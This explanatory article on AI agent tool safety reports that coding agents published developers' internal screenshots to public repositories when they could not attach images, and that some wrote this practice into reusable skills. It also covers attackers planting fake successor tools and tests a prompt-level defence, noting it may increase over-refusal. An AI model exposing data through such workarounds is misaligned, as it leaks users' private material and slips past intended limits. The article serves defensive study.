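An agent that can't use one tool may find another way to finish the task, and the alternative can be more dangerous. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, describes how this happened with screenshots. Developers had asked agents to attach pictures of their work for colleagues to review. GitHub lets people attach images through a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line and couldn't use that feature. Many put the images in public repositories instead, where anyone could see them.

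Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. In around a third of those organisations, developers were using gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots. At several large ones, the agent had found gitshot on its own. At one software company, more than a dozen agents started posting publicly within a week and wrote the practice into a skill they used for every task. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour in its lab with Claude Code and the model Claude Opus 5. The agent's reasoning showed that it created a public repository because it saw no other way to let reviewers see the images.

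Glow Labs was looking for leaks, so the study doesn't measure how often agents choose a dangerous workaround. None of the agents was reacting to a refused stale tool, but a refusal puts an agent in much the same position, since it still has a task to finish and has lost the normal way to do it.

The agent might also write a replacement itself. This can be fine for a temperature converter, whose results are easy to check. But a payment tool that an agent writes in a few minutes could easily have more flaws than the abandoned one, and it would have no other users to report problems.

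To reduce this risk, harness makers should name an approved alternative in the refusal message or, if there is none, tell the agent to stop and ask the user. They should also apply the same limits to code the agent writes as to the refused tool, so that the agent gains no access by working around the refusal.

### Faked activity

A harness that looks for an active replacement could pick a fake like the cryptocurrency servers Apiiro discovered. This makes replacing a stale tool riskier than refusing to call it. An attacker can watch for popular tools that are about to be discontinued, publish a "maintained successor" and wait for harnesses to recommend it.

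A publisher's identity is harder to fake than activity. Unity named the replacement for its own server, and Codeep switched to Brave's own server for Brave Search. In both cases, the company that runs the underlying product publishes the tool. A harness could switch to such a tool with the user's approval after confirming the publisher's identity. It should treat any other replacement as a new tool that needs a full review. Attackers sometimes take over real accounts, so even an official replacement should start with only the permissions it needs.

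### Guarding a tool that nobody will repair

Sometimes a user needs a flawed tool that has no maintainer and no good substitute. SpellSmith, a defence from Shi and colleagues, tries to make such a tool safer without changing its code. It changes what the model reads about the tool and makes the model check its own calls:

1. SpellSmith reads the tool's name, description and input format. It looks for sensitive abilities, such as running commands, and for inputs that an attacker might control, such as a file path or web address. From these it lists the types of flaw the tool might have, without needing to prove that any of them exists.
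2. It adds this information to the tool's description, along with rules about which requests to reject and what to check first.
3. Before each call, the model reconsiders whether the call fits the user's request, whether the user seems authorised, and whether the inputs look dangerous. It can then change the call or refuse to make it. It may do the same after a call if the result could affect later ones.

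The new description of Markdownify's web page tool might include an instruction never to request an address on a private network. The tool's code would still accept one, but the model would be less likely to send it.

Shi and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-4o with their 792 malicious prompts. They also tried a general warning about this class of flaw, and a warning that described the wrong flaw. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

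| Added to the description | No check before the call | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The percentages fit three attempts with each prompt, or 2,376 in total. If so, the full defence let through a single attack.

The check before the call provides most of the protection, cutting successful attacks to 2.19% by itself. A harness could add this check without analysing any tools, but each call would need an extra model turn.

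The warning about the wrong flaw worked better than the general one, so a detailed warning may have made GPT-4o more likely to refuse any request, rather than helping it recognize a particular danger. It could then refuse legitimate requests too, but these results don't show how often, because all 792 prompts were attacks.

SpellSmith's design also limits its protection. It assumes that the server is honest, so it offers no protection once a stranger has taken over the server's address. It can't block an attacker who contacts the server without going through the model. And it can warn about a dangerous input only if the tool's name, description or input format gives some hint of the danger.

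The test used only GPT-4o, and newer models may respond differently to the added warnings. SpellSmith relies on the model's judgment, so a user who has to keep an unpatched browser server should also run it in a container to limit the damage if the model decides wrongly.
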